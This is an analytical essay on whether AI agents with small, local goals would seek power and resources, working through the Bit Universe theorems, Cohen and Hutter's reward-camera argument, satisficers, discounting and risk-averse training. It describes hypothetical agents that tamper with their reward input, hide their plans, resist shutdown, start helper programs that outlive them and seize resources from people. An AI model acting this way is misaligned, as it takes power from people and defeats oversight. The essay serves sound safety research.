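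Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no resources beyond those the agent put in. Burning oil in the room's boiler is a null action, even though it warms the air, because it produces no oil. Draining a neighbour's oil tank is a non-null action because the agent ends up with more oil than it put in.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action returns something extra. If the plan needs no initial resources, it is a free lunch. The paper's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them. This strictly fits the definition only if the panels are built and generate that energy within a single step. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

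### What the theorems establish

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. If b is an optimal strategy and region i contains a cheap lunch compatible with b, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

The proof takes an optimal strategy b that takes nothing from region i and adds the cheap lunch to it. The lunch uses only idle resources and returns them all, so the agent can still do everything it had planned elsewhere. The other regions end up in the same states, and the agent doesn't care how region i ends up. The new strategy has the same utility as b, so it is optimal too. A free lunch is compatible with any strategy, so the result holds for free lunches whatever the agent values elsewhere.

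Theorem 1's conclusion is weak because it concerns only "some optimal strategy." If a thousand strategies tie for best, one of them may strip region i of its resources while the other 999 leave it alone, and the model doesn't specify which one the agent picks. The theorem shows only that the agent's indifference to region i doesn't guarantee the region's safety.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives a similar result without dividing the world into regions. If an agent keeps all its old options and gains new ones without any loss, the best value it can attain stays the same or rises. The paper adds that, in practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response.

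Theorem 2 reaches a stronger conclusion by adding the condition that the resources are useful. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs to carry out a better plan b for those other regions, and is compatible with b. If

U(b) > u,

and the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

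For the proof, let uᵢ be the fixed value the agent assigns to region i. A strategy that takes nothing from region i can reach at most u + uᵢ. The better plan, supplied by the cheap lunch, reaches U(b) + uᵢ, which is more, so taking nothing cannot be optimal. Since there is no tie to break here, an agent that always chooses an optimal strategy is certain to take something.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about region i a little. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and worst values it assigns to the region's states. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from region i if

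U(b) > u + Δuᵢ.

Theorems 2 and 3 apply to one region at a time, which matters when several regions could supply the same resource. Suppose the controller needs one tank of oil and two neighbours each have one. It must take oil from one of them, but the theorems don't show that it will take oil from either particular neighbour, because it can do without each one's oil by taking the other's.

### The Bit Universe

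Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region has m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent may burn one bit in each region, which turns a 0 or 1 permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend one unit in each region to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region.

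Suppose the weight is zero for region h and positive everywhere else. If at least m bits outside region h start at 0, every optimal strategy burns all of region h's bits, or all but one.

Suppose the agent has finished and two bits in region h are still unburned. If any bit elsewhere is still 0, the agent could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0s remain elsewhere, region h has supplied at most m − 2 units of energy, which is too few to turn the m zeros into 1s, so the agent must have burned at least one bit outside region h. It could have burned one of the two spare bits instead and, if necessary, used the other to turn the bit outside region h into a 1. In both cases the agent could have done better, so its strategy wasn't optimal.

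If the agent gives region h a positive weight, it also changes the region. It turns some of the bits into 1s and burns others, leaving at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that people living in region h would probably be unhappy in both cases, because human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match what the agent wants.

### A goal that covers one region

The condition that at least m bits start at 0 ensures that the agent has a use for everything in region h. An agent with a local goal may not have a use for all of it. Suppose each region has eight bits and the agent values only one region, its target, which starts with five 1s and three 0s. The agent starts with no energy.

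| Bits burned outside the target | Most 1s the target can end with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 |
| More than 3 | 8 |

With no outside energy, the agent's best plan is to burn one of the target's three 0s and use the energy to repair another. The burned bit is lost for good, and burning a 1 to repair the third 0 would gain nothing, so the target ends with six 1s. To get all eight, the agent must burn three bits elsewhere. If all the other regions count as one region, Theorem 2 applies, because 8 is greater than 6.

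After those three bits, the agent has nothing more to gain. Even if all eight target bits had started at 0, eight burned bits would have been enough, whether the universe held ten other regions or ten million. A small goal that the agent can fully meet therefore limits how much it must take. Thorstad complained that the usefulness of power doesn't determine how much of it an agent will pursue, but in this case the target determines the amount.

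The agent is indifferent to whether it burns a fourth bit. It could toss a coin for each spare bit, burn about half of everything outside its target, and do as well by its own standards as if it had stopped at three. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents as extracting resources when their usefulness outweighs the cost of extraction. A fourth bit has no use for this agent, so even a tiny cost for each burned bit would make it stop at exactly three.

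The agent needs only three bits, but if people live in the only other region, it takes the bits from them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an AI system's unintended but modest wants become dangerous when the best way to satisfy them is to get around the developers' control. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, yet hunger rarely makes anyone dangerous where food is cheap. In the Bit Universe, a developer could give the agent three units of energy at the start. The agent could then reach eight 1s without touching another region, so it would have no reason to take anything.

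### How much the agent would have to care

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the results for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. Thorstad cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, and an agent that doesn't care about people can be expected to treat them similarly. But the argument for AI risk is supposed to cover agents that do care about people. Thorstad also notes that the weights in the Bit Universe presumably come from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large weight.

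The example with three 0s shows how large the weight would need to be. Suppose the only other region belongs to people, its eight bits all start at 1, and the agent values each of these bits at w, compared with 1 for each 1 in its target. If it burns one of the people's bits, it gains 1 and loses w. If it burns three, it gains 2 and loses 3w. It therefore burns three if w is below 0.5, one if w is between 0.5 and 1, and none if w is above 1.

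(Theorem 3 covers only weights below 0.25. It compares the gain of 2 with 8w, the loss of the whole region, although the agent would never burn that much.)

A modest weight is therefore enough in this example, but an agent with a purely local goal gives the human region no weight. If designers want a heating controller to take the neighbours into account, they have to give it a second goal that extends beyond the room. Thorstad's remedy may well be good, but it protects the neighbours by making the system's goals less local.

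### Adding noise to the target

The target in this model is much safer than any real room. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so the target changes only when the agent changes it, and no power cut or cold front can reach it from outside. The agent is outside the universe and can't break down. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing its death by removing all its effective actions once certain regions enter certain states, but they call this kind of fix somewhat ad hoc.

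Because only the final state counts, a controller in this model could also leave the room freezing for fifty years and warm it just before the end. Thorstad's restatement of the model instead sums utility over every step. That would give the agent a reason to repair its three 0s quickly, but three units would still be enough, because repaired bits stay repaired.

Random noise changes the amount. The following extension is not in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper. Suppose each of the eight target bits has a probability of 0.01 of flipping at each step, and all eight must be right at every one of 1,000 steps. The agent may repair any number of flipped bits before the next check, since the original limit of one repair per step would sometimes be too slow. The expected number of repairs is

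8 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 80.

The agent now needs about 80 units of energy, on top of the three for the original 0s. Getting 80 units takes all the bits in ten regions, so keeping one region in order uses up ten others.

The amount is proportional to both the horizon and the noise. Over a million steps, the agent would need about 80,000 units, or 10,000 regions. If insulation cut the chance of a flip to 0.001, the 1,000 steps would take about eight units, or a single region. Better boundary defence thus reduces both the damage from each disturbance and the resources the agent has to take from elsewhere.

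If a coding agent has to keep a codebase's eight tests passing, and each of 1,000 later changes has a 1% chance of breaking each test, the agent will have to make about 80 repairs. To get the tests to pass once, it needs enough computing time to fix whatever fails today. To keep them passing for years, it needs a continuing supply of computing time, and so a continuing source of money or machines.

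Noise also makes the total number of repairs uncertain. An agent that stocks exactly 80 units has a substantial chance of running out, and in about 2% of runs it will need more than 98 repairs.

### How much energy a room needs

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give figures to show that the Earth's surface is worth stripping. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. A one-kilowatt electric heater uses 8.64 × 10⁷ joules a day, which is about as much energy as nine square metres of land receive from sunlight.

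These figures come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), which examines how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world. According to that paper, visible sunlight may provide at most 10⁷ joules over a cloudless eight-hour day. Real equipment would waste much of this energy. *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025) assumes that modern solar panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, which raises the area needed from nine square metres to about 43.

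Clamons also gives an average of 340 watts of incoming sunlight per square metre, of which the atmosphere absorbs or reflects roughly half. At that average, which includes nights, the heater needs about 29 square metres of panels. Either area would fit on the roof of a fairly large house, although the controller would also need to store energy for the night and the winter.

Living things are a stock of fuel that the controller could burn only once. The plants on an average square metre of land would run the heater for about 28 hours. Fifty years of heating would take 1.6 × 10¹² joules, or everything living on about 1.6 hectares, slightly more than two football pitches. The owner of that land would have reason to object, but the area is negligible compared with the Earth's land surface, so the controller would have no need to strip the planet for fuel to heat the room.

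### Would it leave people alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even if an agent can get far more energy from solar panels in the asteroid belt, it can take the Earth's energy as well. They are replying to critics who say that powerful AI systems will leave humanity alone because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. To show that an agent would spare the Earth, one must show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same reasoning to trade, since an agent that doesn't care about people will trade with them only while trading brings in more than force would.

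Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) quantifies a similar reply in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. He argues that very rich people don't give away even tiny sums for purposes they don't share.

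The reply works for an agent that can always use more energy, as most of the agents in the Bit Universe can, but not for one that has already met its goal. A controller with enough panels for its room gains nothing by also taking the energy of the Earth and the asteroid belt, so taking it isn't worth even a small effort.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* was about agents with large ambitions, and two later arguments are meant to extend the worry to agents with more modest ambitions. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes an AI that can mostly satisfy its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. If even one of its many goals has no upper limit, it will still want everything else for that goal. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody.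 Its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

Both arguments may be right about the systems that companies will build, but neither shows that a system with only a local goal would need more than its panel. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does argue that such a system could use more. Its example is an AI whose only goal is to paint one car red, which could use extra energy to make sure the car was red and to defend it against anyone who might repaint it. Certainty and protection have no value in the Bit Universe, because the agent there already knows how everything will turn out.

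Even a system that needs few resources has to get them from somewhere, and it will tend to use whichever are easiest to reach. If it needs 43 square metres to collect sunlight and the easiest place to find them is a neighbour's roof, it will tend to take the roof, even though sunlight is abundant in the asteroid belt.

### Assumptions about the environment

Tarsney objects that theorems like these rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world of discrete regions, an agent that chooses how to divide resources among them, and particular rules for how each region changes and produces new resources. The instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a result that depends on this particular environment can give it only limited support. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept part of this objection, describing their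 model as simple and noting that the real world has no built-in boundaries between regions.

For a small target, the assumption of separate regions matters most, because it makes the agent indifferent between stopping at three bits and burning a fourth. The agent would have a reason to stop at three if burning another could provoke the neighbours, and a reason to go on if it could remove a threat. The model rules out both effects, so the theorems can't show which is more likely.

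Tarsney's own framework does not use regions. In it, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some others, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first, though some agents will find the two equally good. If the range grows in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others is strictly better off.

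This stronger result doesn't apply to an agent that can already reach its target with certainty. Its range can't grow in every direction, because no lottery offers a better chance than certainty. More power may not harm the agent, but the agent has no reason to sacrifice anything for it. Few real controllers can be certain of reaching their targets, because boilers fail and forecasts are sometimes wrong.

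Tarsney also describes agents that are "easy to please", meaning that they find most outcomes nearly as good as possible. They want power mainly to protect against the few outcomes they consider terrible. A controller in a warm room with enough panels on the roof is easy to please because its goal is satisfied by almost any state of the wider world in which the room stays at 21 °C. It has little use for more fuel but may still have reason to seek more protection.

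## Pursuing ever greater certainty about a small target

A controller with all the fuel it needs can still add a second battery, then a third, then a wall against floods, each making a cold room slightly less likely. If the controller values nothing except that room, it may never have a reason to stop. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses how an agent might come to care only about its own reward signal. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth, even if its only target were the picture from one camera.

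### The camera that must always see a 1

The agent learns by reinforcement, working out from experience which actions bring it numerical rewards. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

The designers want the agent to improve the world, but the agent has to discover what its rewards depend on. Its experience fits two explanations equally well: reward matches either the number on the box or the number the camera records. A capable agent can test this by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the explanation the designers intended. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera record a 1.

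In a version from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the camera is supposed to detect a smiling person, and the agent glues a photograph of one onto the sensor.

So far the agent has only tampered with its input, as Shimi predicted for extremely local goals. But its goal is to keep seeing a 1 forever, and an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling person could damage the camera. Using more energy can always reduce these risks a little further. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the agent to build a fortress around the camera and keep strengthening it until people have no energy left to live on. In the Oxford account, the agent might also kill anyone who could remove the photograph.

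The fortress defends the target at its boundary, so the agent could protect it without ever going after an asteroid. The agent could still have worldwide reach, because it would gather energy from across the world to build the walls.

### Six assumptions

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists the six assumptions behind the 2022 paper. He also gives deliberately optimistic estimates of how often each would fail among very advanced agents if their developers made no effort to avoid it.

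| Assumption | In the camera example | Cohen's odds that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It notices that reward may depend on the camera | 10% that it fails for 5% or more of agents |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly | It sees that the question is worth settling | 40% that it fails for 40% or more |
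| It has no strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers intended | It takes the camera explanation seriously | 25% that it fails for 35% or more |
| An experiment to separate the explanations is possible and costs little | It can hold up a piece of paper | 30% that it fails for 30% or more |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | It can find some way to control what the camera sees | 15% that it fails for 10% or more |
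| It can beat a weaker player in any game that it is possible to win | People can't stop it | 5% that it fails for 1% or more |

He gives a 10% chance that every one of these agents would break at least one assumption.

Some critics doubt that an agent trained with rewards would try to get reward at all. They point out that human brains learn partly from rewards, yet most people don't devote their lives to maximizing dopamine. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that, and an agent that has learned this strategy will find that it works elsewhere too. Cohen also thinks many human desires are innate, which makes people a poor guide to agents that learn everything from reward. The video game example shows that a very capable agent must be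 able to pursue reward deliberately, but not that it would do so in every setting.

That dispute matters less for the heating controller. Most of the assumptions explain how an agent comes to care about its camera instead of the world, but the controller has a small target from the start. Of the six assumptions, the argument from that target to worldwide reach needs only those that say the controller can gain power and defeat anyone who resists. It also depends on two claims outside the six, that extra energy always makes the target safer and that the controller has no other use for the energy.

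### Buttons, cauldrons and paperclips

Other writers have made the same argument with different small targets. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a superintelligence that wants one button to stay pressed for as long as possible. It builds fortresses around the button and stores energy to maintain the fortresses and repair the button. Nate Soares's example is an agent that can always make it slightly more certain that a cauldron is full. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips and keeps recounting them, because it can never completely rule out a mistake.

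Arbital also gives a condition under which a goal implies using every available joule. For every plan π, there must be another plan π′ that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility:

E[U | π′] > E[U | π].

A paperclip maximizer meets the condition because more energy makes more paperclips. For an AI whose goal is to keep a button pressed, more energy can raise the probability that the button stays pressed. It would choose a plan that uses up another star and achieves a probability of 0.9999 over one that spares the star and achieves 0.999.

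The condition holds for a small target if success is never certain, more effort always makes success more likely, and the agent places no value on what the effort uses up. If any of these is false, the agent will stop adding effort at some point.

### Can an agent be certain of success?

No controller can be certain that a room will stay warm for the next fifty years. But a coding agent that must make the tests pass once has met its goal after a successful run, and nothing that happens later can undo that, so the agent can only be wrong about whether the run succeeded.

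This kind of doubt gives an agent less reason to act than the paperclip story suggests. If the agent values passing tests, it gains nothing just by becoming more certain that they passed. A check is useful only when it might reveal a failure that the agent can still repair. Recounting paperclips makes sense because the AI can make another one if the count is short. If the goal was a full cauldron at one o'clock, checking at two o'clock will not help.

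A stubborn agent could still doubt its clock, or suspect that it had misread the order and the deadline was three o'clock. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about this sort of agent in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, where they say that a single goal the AI is never sure it has accomplished could absorb the universe's resources "in tiny increments of confidence". A deadline makes such doubts very unlikely to be correct, but it doesn't rule them out, and whether an agent acts on them depends on what it would have to give up to do so.

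### Does more effort always help?

Backups work well when they fail independently. If each battery has a one in ten chance of failing, two batteries both fail one time in a hundred, and all three fail one time in a thousand. But a flood in the basement would ruin all of them together. Once flooding is the main remaining risk, a fourth battery adds almost no protection, and the controller has to turn to a different kind.

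Arbital cautions that showing something is useful doesn't show that it is the best option. A $20,000 ticket and a $400 ticket will both get a traveller to San Francisco, and the $400 one is better because the traveller has other uses for the remaining $19,600. Similarly, burying the camera may protect it from most asteroids with far less energy than a shield in orbit would take. But an agent that values only the camera has no other uses for the energy it saves, so it would bury the camera and build the shield as well.

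Effort can also make failure more likely. A large fortress contains machinery that can malfunction, and people who notice it being built may attack it. Cohen expects an advanced agent to hide its plans until nobody can stop them, and he thinks switching the agent off might come too late. By then it could have started a helper program that keeps securing a computer's reward channel after that computer has stopped running.

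### Where effort would stop

A simple model shows how much depends on the price of effort. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Cohen and colleagues. Let p₀ be the probability of failure without any protection, V the value of success, E the amount of effort and c the cost of each unit. Suppose every E₀ units of effort divide the remaining risk by about 2.7, so that the risk is p₀·exp(−E/E₀). The agent wants to minimize

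p₀V·exp(−E/E₀) + cE.

It keeps going as long as one more unit of effort reduces the expected loss by more than c. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping point:

E = E₀ ln(p₀V / (cE₀)).

With p₀ = 0.1, V = 1, E₀ = 1 and c = 0.000001, the agent stops after about 11.5 units of effort, when the remaining risk is one in a million.

If the risk instead falls as p₀/(1 + E), each further unit achieves much less. The agent then stops at √(p₀V/c) − 1, or about 315 units, and accepts a remaining risk of about one in 3,000.

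| Cost of one unit of effort | Units spent if risk falls exponentially | Units spent if risk falls as 1/(1 + E) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 | 315 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 18.4 | 9,999 |
| 10⁻¹² | 25.3 | 316,227 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

Independent backups produce the exponential curve. The slower curve better fits threats that come in every size, such as asteroids, because a stronger shield stops somewhat larger rocks but larger, rarer ones always remain. If the agent's penalty for each unit of effort falls to a millionth of what it was, the agent puts in only slightly more than twice as much effort under the exponential curve, but a thousand times as much under the slower one.

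Suppose a coding agent's successful test run has a 10% chance of being a fluke, and each rerun catches 90% of the remaining errors. With the same value and cost as before, only the first five reruns are worthwhile.

When effort is free, both curves give the same result as the camera argument. The agent never stops, however small its target.

Even when effort is free, the risk of backfiring can limit how much of it an agent uses. Suppose each unit of effort adds a one-in-a-million chance that someone will notice and destroy the camera. With the exponential curve, the agent again stops at 11.5 units. Making the camera more valuable doesn't change this limit, because it raises the gain from more effort and the loss from discovery by the same factor. If V were a thousand times larger, this agent would still stop at 11.5 units, while an agent whose effort wasn't free would use 18.4. However, a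 more capable agent might reduce the chance of discovery to one in a trillion per unit, and it would then use 25.3 units.

Limited precision can also stop an agent. A computer that stores the probability of success as a standard 64-bit number rounds it to exactly 1 once the risk is below roughly 10⁻¹⁶. The agent would then calculate no gain from further effort. It would reach that point after about 35 units of effort on the exponential curve and about 10¹⁵ units on the slower one. An agent that stored the probability of failure instead could keep going on either curve.

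### Settling for good enough

A designer could build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough chance of success, such as 99%. A satisficing controller with a working radiator and a battery already has an adequate plan and no reason to look for a better one. But it also has no reason to avoid plans that do far more than necessary, just as the agent in the Bit Universe was indifferent to burning a fourth bit.

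Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this weakness in *Can we just make it lazy?*. They imagine a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hands all the work over to it. A smart enough satisficer might find creating such a mind as easy as doing the job itself, and the new mind need not be a satisficer. The original satisficer might even remove its own laziness, if doing so took little enough effort.

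How likely a satisficer is to build a more powerful AI depends on the job. That might be the easiest way to cure cancer, but turning on the radiator is an easier way to warm a room, however clever the controller is. A designer could also tell the satisficer to choose whichever adequate plan takes the least effort. That would help only if the effort of any helper counted too, because otherwise delegating would always seem to take little effort.

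In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could instil such a rule. They predict that penalizing an AI on practice problems for doing too much or persisting too long would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail as the AI grew and modified itself. In their view, pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable plan than pushing it a little, never too hard, and never building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from past research but offer no experiment to support it. Their claim is also about what training can produce, so it wouldn't count against a satisficer that someone did manage to build.

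*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* also makes a commercial argument. It argues that companies have already had AIs that acted a bit lazy, and retrained them to push harder. This applies well to coding agents, because customers want one that keeps working until the tests pass. It applies less well to heating controllers, because one that kept working after the room was warm would only raise the bills.

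Cohen considers a relative of the satisficer called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better portion of the actions a person might plausibly take. Few people would seize a power station to warm a cold room, so a quantilizer rarely would either. Cohen agrees that quantilizers avoid his argument but worries that the approach may severely limit what the agent can do. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

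### Caps and discounts

Limiting the reward is another possible remedy, and Holtman (2020) gives a reason for it in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. If an agent could get someone to install a reward function that gave infinite reward, it would be strongly motivated to find loopholes in any penalty meant to prevent this. Holtman's own solution is a balancing term that makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone changes its reward function.

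A cap on each reward doesn't weaken the camera argument, because the camera's number already has a maximum of 1 and the agent is trying to make that maximum more likely. A cap on the total reward would weaken it. If rewards stopped counting after the camera had seen a 1 for a thousand hours, the agent would have no reason to guard against an asteroid due next century, though it would still have reason to make sure of the thousand hours.

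The agent also stops earlier if it values success less, unless effort carries no penalty. In the model above, cutting V from 1 to 0.001 reduces the agent's effort from 11.5 units to 4.6 on the exponential curve, and from 315 to 9 on the slower one.

Discounting gives later rewards less weight. Holtman defines an agent's utility as the sum

Σ γᵗRₜ,

where Rₜ is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per year, a reward a thousand years away counts for about 0.00004 of the same reward today. Suppose the camera earns a reward of 1 each year, and an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it in any year. Removing that danger forever is worth about 0.01 of one year's reward. If γ is 0.9, it is worth about 0.00009.

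Both values are above zero, so an agent with free energy would still build the shield. If it must cover the camera during construction and go without reward, the shield is worth an interruption of up to about three and a half days with γ at 0.99, but only about 47 minutes with γ at 0.9. Discounting therefore discourages protection most when it takes time that the agent would otherwise spend collecting reward. Cohen accepts that an agent with a short horizon may find that even the experiment with the paper is not worth doing, but he expects many organizations to want agents that plan for the long term.

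### An agent with something to lose

An agent that wants near-certainty has reason to be careful about fighting people. Suppose the camera will keep seeing a 1 with probability 0.999 if the agent leaves everyone alone. Trying to take over the world makes sense only if it offers better odds than that, after accounting for the risk that the attempt fails and somebody unplugs the camera.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to train this caution into AI systems deliberately. Each extra dollar should matter less to the AI than the one before, as in the utility function

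u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However much the AI gains, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing vast resources by rebelling, and a 51% chance of receiving a payment if it cooperates. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. By contrast, an AI that valued every dollar equally would cooperate only for a promise of about 98% of everything it could seize.

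One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AIs need this training so that they don't finish a task and then use up the world's resources to make sure they measured the result correctly. The training wouldn't prevent that by itself, because it changes how much the AI values money, not how much it values a slightly better chance of having done the task. The AI also never completely stops wanting money. At $1,000 its utility is about 0.99995, and it would still take more if doing so were free and safe.

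Forethought acknowledges that caution won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. The camera argument is about such an AI, and an agent that wants to protect something forever can wait until it is strong enough. Caution may therefore protect people from weaker systems for a time. Forethought suggests using that time to get those systems to help with safety research and to reveal any hidden goals.

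People can also reliably supply what the agent wants, which improves its odds of getting it by cooperating. This takes few resources when the target is small. However, Redwood Research points out that if the AI also wants to disempower its developers for some other reason, meeting its easily satisfied wants leaves it free to concentrate on that.

### Agents that want other things too

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the AI with a diver who runs out of air. The diver will fight to reach the surface, but a person with enough oxygen doesn't keep stockpiling canisters. By the logic of the camera argument they should, because they are never certain of having oxygen next year. They stop because canisters take money and space that they want for other things. In the model above, these other goals make c greater than zero.

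Competing goals can stop an AI from devoting everything to any one of them, but it can still use everything in pursuing them all. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if even one of an AI's many goals is insatiable, the AI will use whatever the others leave to pursue it. Other goals protect people only if at least one of them gives the AI a reason to leave people alone.

The argument for AI catastrophe depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. This is a stronger claim than that they would seek some power, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have not established it.

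The camera argument supports that claim, because it implies that the agent will take everything, but it assumes an agent that gives no weight at all to people. Thorstad notes that an AI might be misaligned only in valuing green tea slightly too much, which would endanger nobody. To cause a catastrophe, an AI must either care far too little about whether it disempowers people or have a goal whose value can grow large enough to outweigh that concern.

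Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme agents. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over months of work on its own.

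Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered every way of rearranging an agent's rewards among the states of its world, and proved that at least as many arrangements favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Since a shutdown leaves only one state, most arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most arrangements favour entering Dreamland. More fundamentally, an agent acts on its own values, so we can learn little about its behaviour from what it would do with rearranged ones.

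That objection is stronger when the goal is local, because we already know what the agent wants and can check whether shutdown would threaten it. Shutting down the camera agent would endanger the camera unless someone else could be relied on to guard it. If a coding agent's tests have already passed, shutting it down doesn't endanger its goal.

Other critics deny that goals like these lead to power-seeking. Richard Ngo has argued that only large-scale goals benefit much from seeking influence. But the paper he wrote with Chan and Mindermann counts long timeframes as one kind of breadth, so making a camera see a 1 forever is a broad goal even though the target is physically small. Completing one successful test run is a narrow goal by any measure. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, has argued that many goals do not favour taking over the world. The model supports her claim when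 effort has a downside or can backfire, but not when an agent is so powerful that the downside and the risk are both close to zero.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea of maximizing. Following Ashby, he describes a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. No computer could work out the value of every combination of those variables, so he concludes that real systems can't have the complete utility functions that arguments for instrumental convergence assume. This is a reasonable objection to an AI that maximizes human happiness, but it is weakest against a local goal, because a thermometer is enough to check that one room is between 20 and 22 °C. A controller can prefer a second battery without a complete theory of value, since it only needs to judge that the battery makes a cold room less likely.

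Heylighen also argues that large language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive. If so, a coding agent would pursue goals for its codebase only while someone asked it to.

### Threats that no fortress could stop

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that could be fully satisfied might not leave people alone. One reason is that it might fear people would build a rival superintelligence.

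Even the heating controller would have reason to guard against a rival AI. A battery protects the room against any number of power cuts, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that wanted the site for something else. If the controller expected someone to build a superintelligence within its fifty years, that would be the biggest threat to the room, and the controller could stop it only where it was being developed. To act, the controller would still have to predict the danger, have some means of interfering with other people's research, and expect that interfering would make the room safer than leaving them alone.

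## Optimizers that search only one domain

To prevent a rival AI from being built, a controller must be able to predict that someone will try to build one. Many very capable systems can't make such predictions. A chess engine would have an easier game if its opponent's computer lost power, but it never tries to cut the power.

A chess engine is a domain-limited optimizer, a system whose objective, model of the world or available actions cover only one domain. In its case all three cover only the board. The objective gives each finished game a value, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The model is the rules of chess, which determine the position that follows each move. The actions are the legal moves. To choose one, the engine calculates the value V(s) of a position s from the positions s′ that are one legal move away:

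V(s) = max V(s′) if the engine is to move,

V(s) = min V(s′) if the opponent is to move.

The engine usually can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and estimates the values of the positions there. Every state s′ in the calculation is an arrangement of pieces. None includes whether the opponent's computer has electricity, so the engine never assigns a value to a power cut.

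A simple repair program is a close equivalent for the codebase. It changes a line of code, reruns the tests and keeps the change if more of them pass. Its objective is the number of passing tests, its model covers only source code and test results, and it can act only by editing the repository's files.

### Lifting one limit at a time

Suppose a designer widens only the chess engine's objective, to cover the prize money of a whole tournament. The engine still represents only positions, so the designer has to translate the new goal into values for positions, and the engine plays much as before. Likewise, a repair program given the objective of increasing its company's profits would still count passing tests. Neither system becomes able to pursue its goal through distant actions, because neither can work out what those actions would do.

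Widening only the model has a larger effect. A laptop with a low battery may slow its processor to save power, and a chess program running on it will then examine fewer positions and play worse moves. An opposing engine whose model included this fact could steer toward long, complicated games to drain the battery. It would make only legal moves, and its goal would concern only the board, but it would deliberately influence something outside the board.

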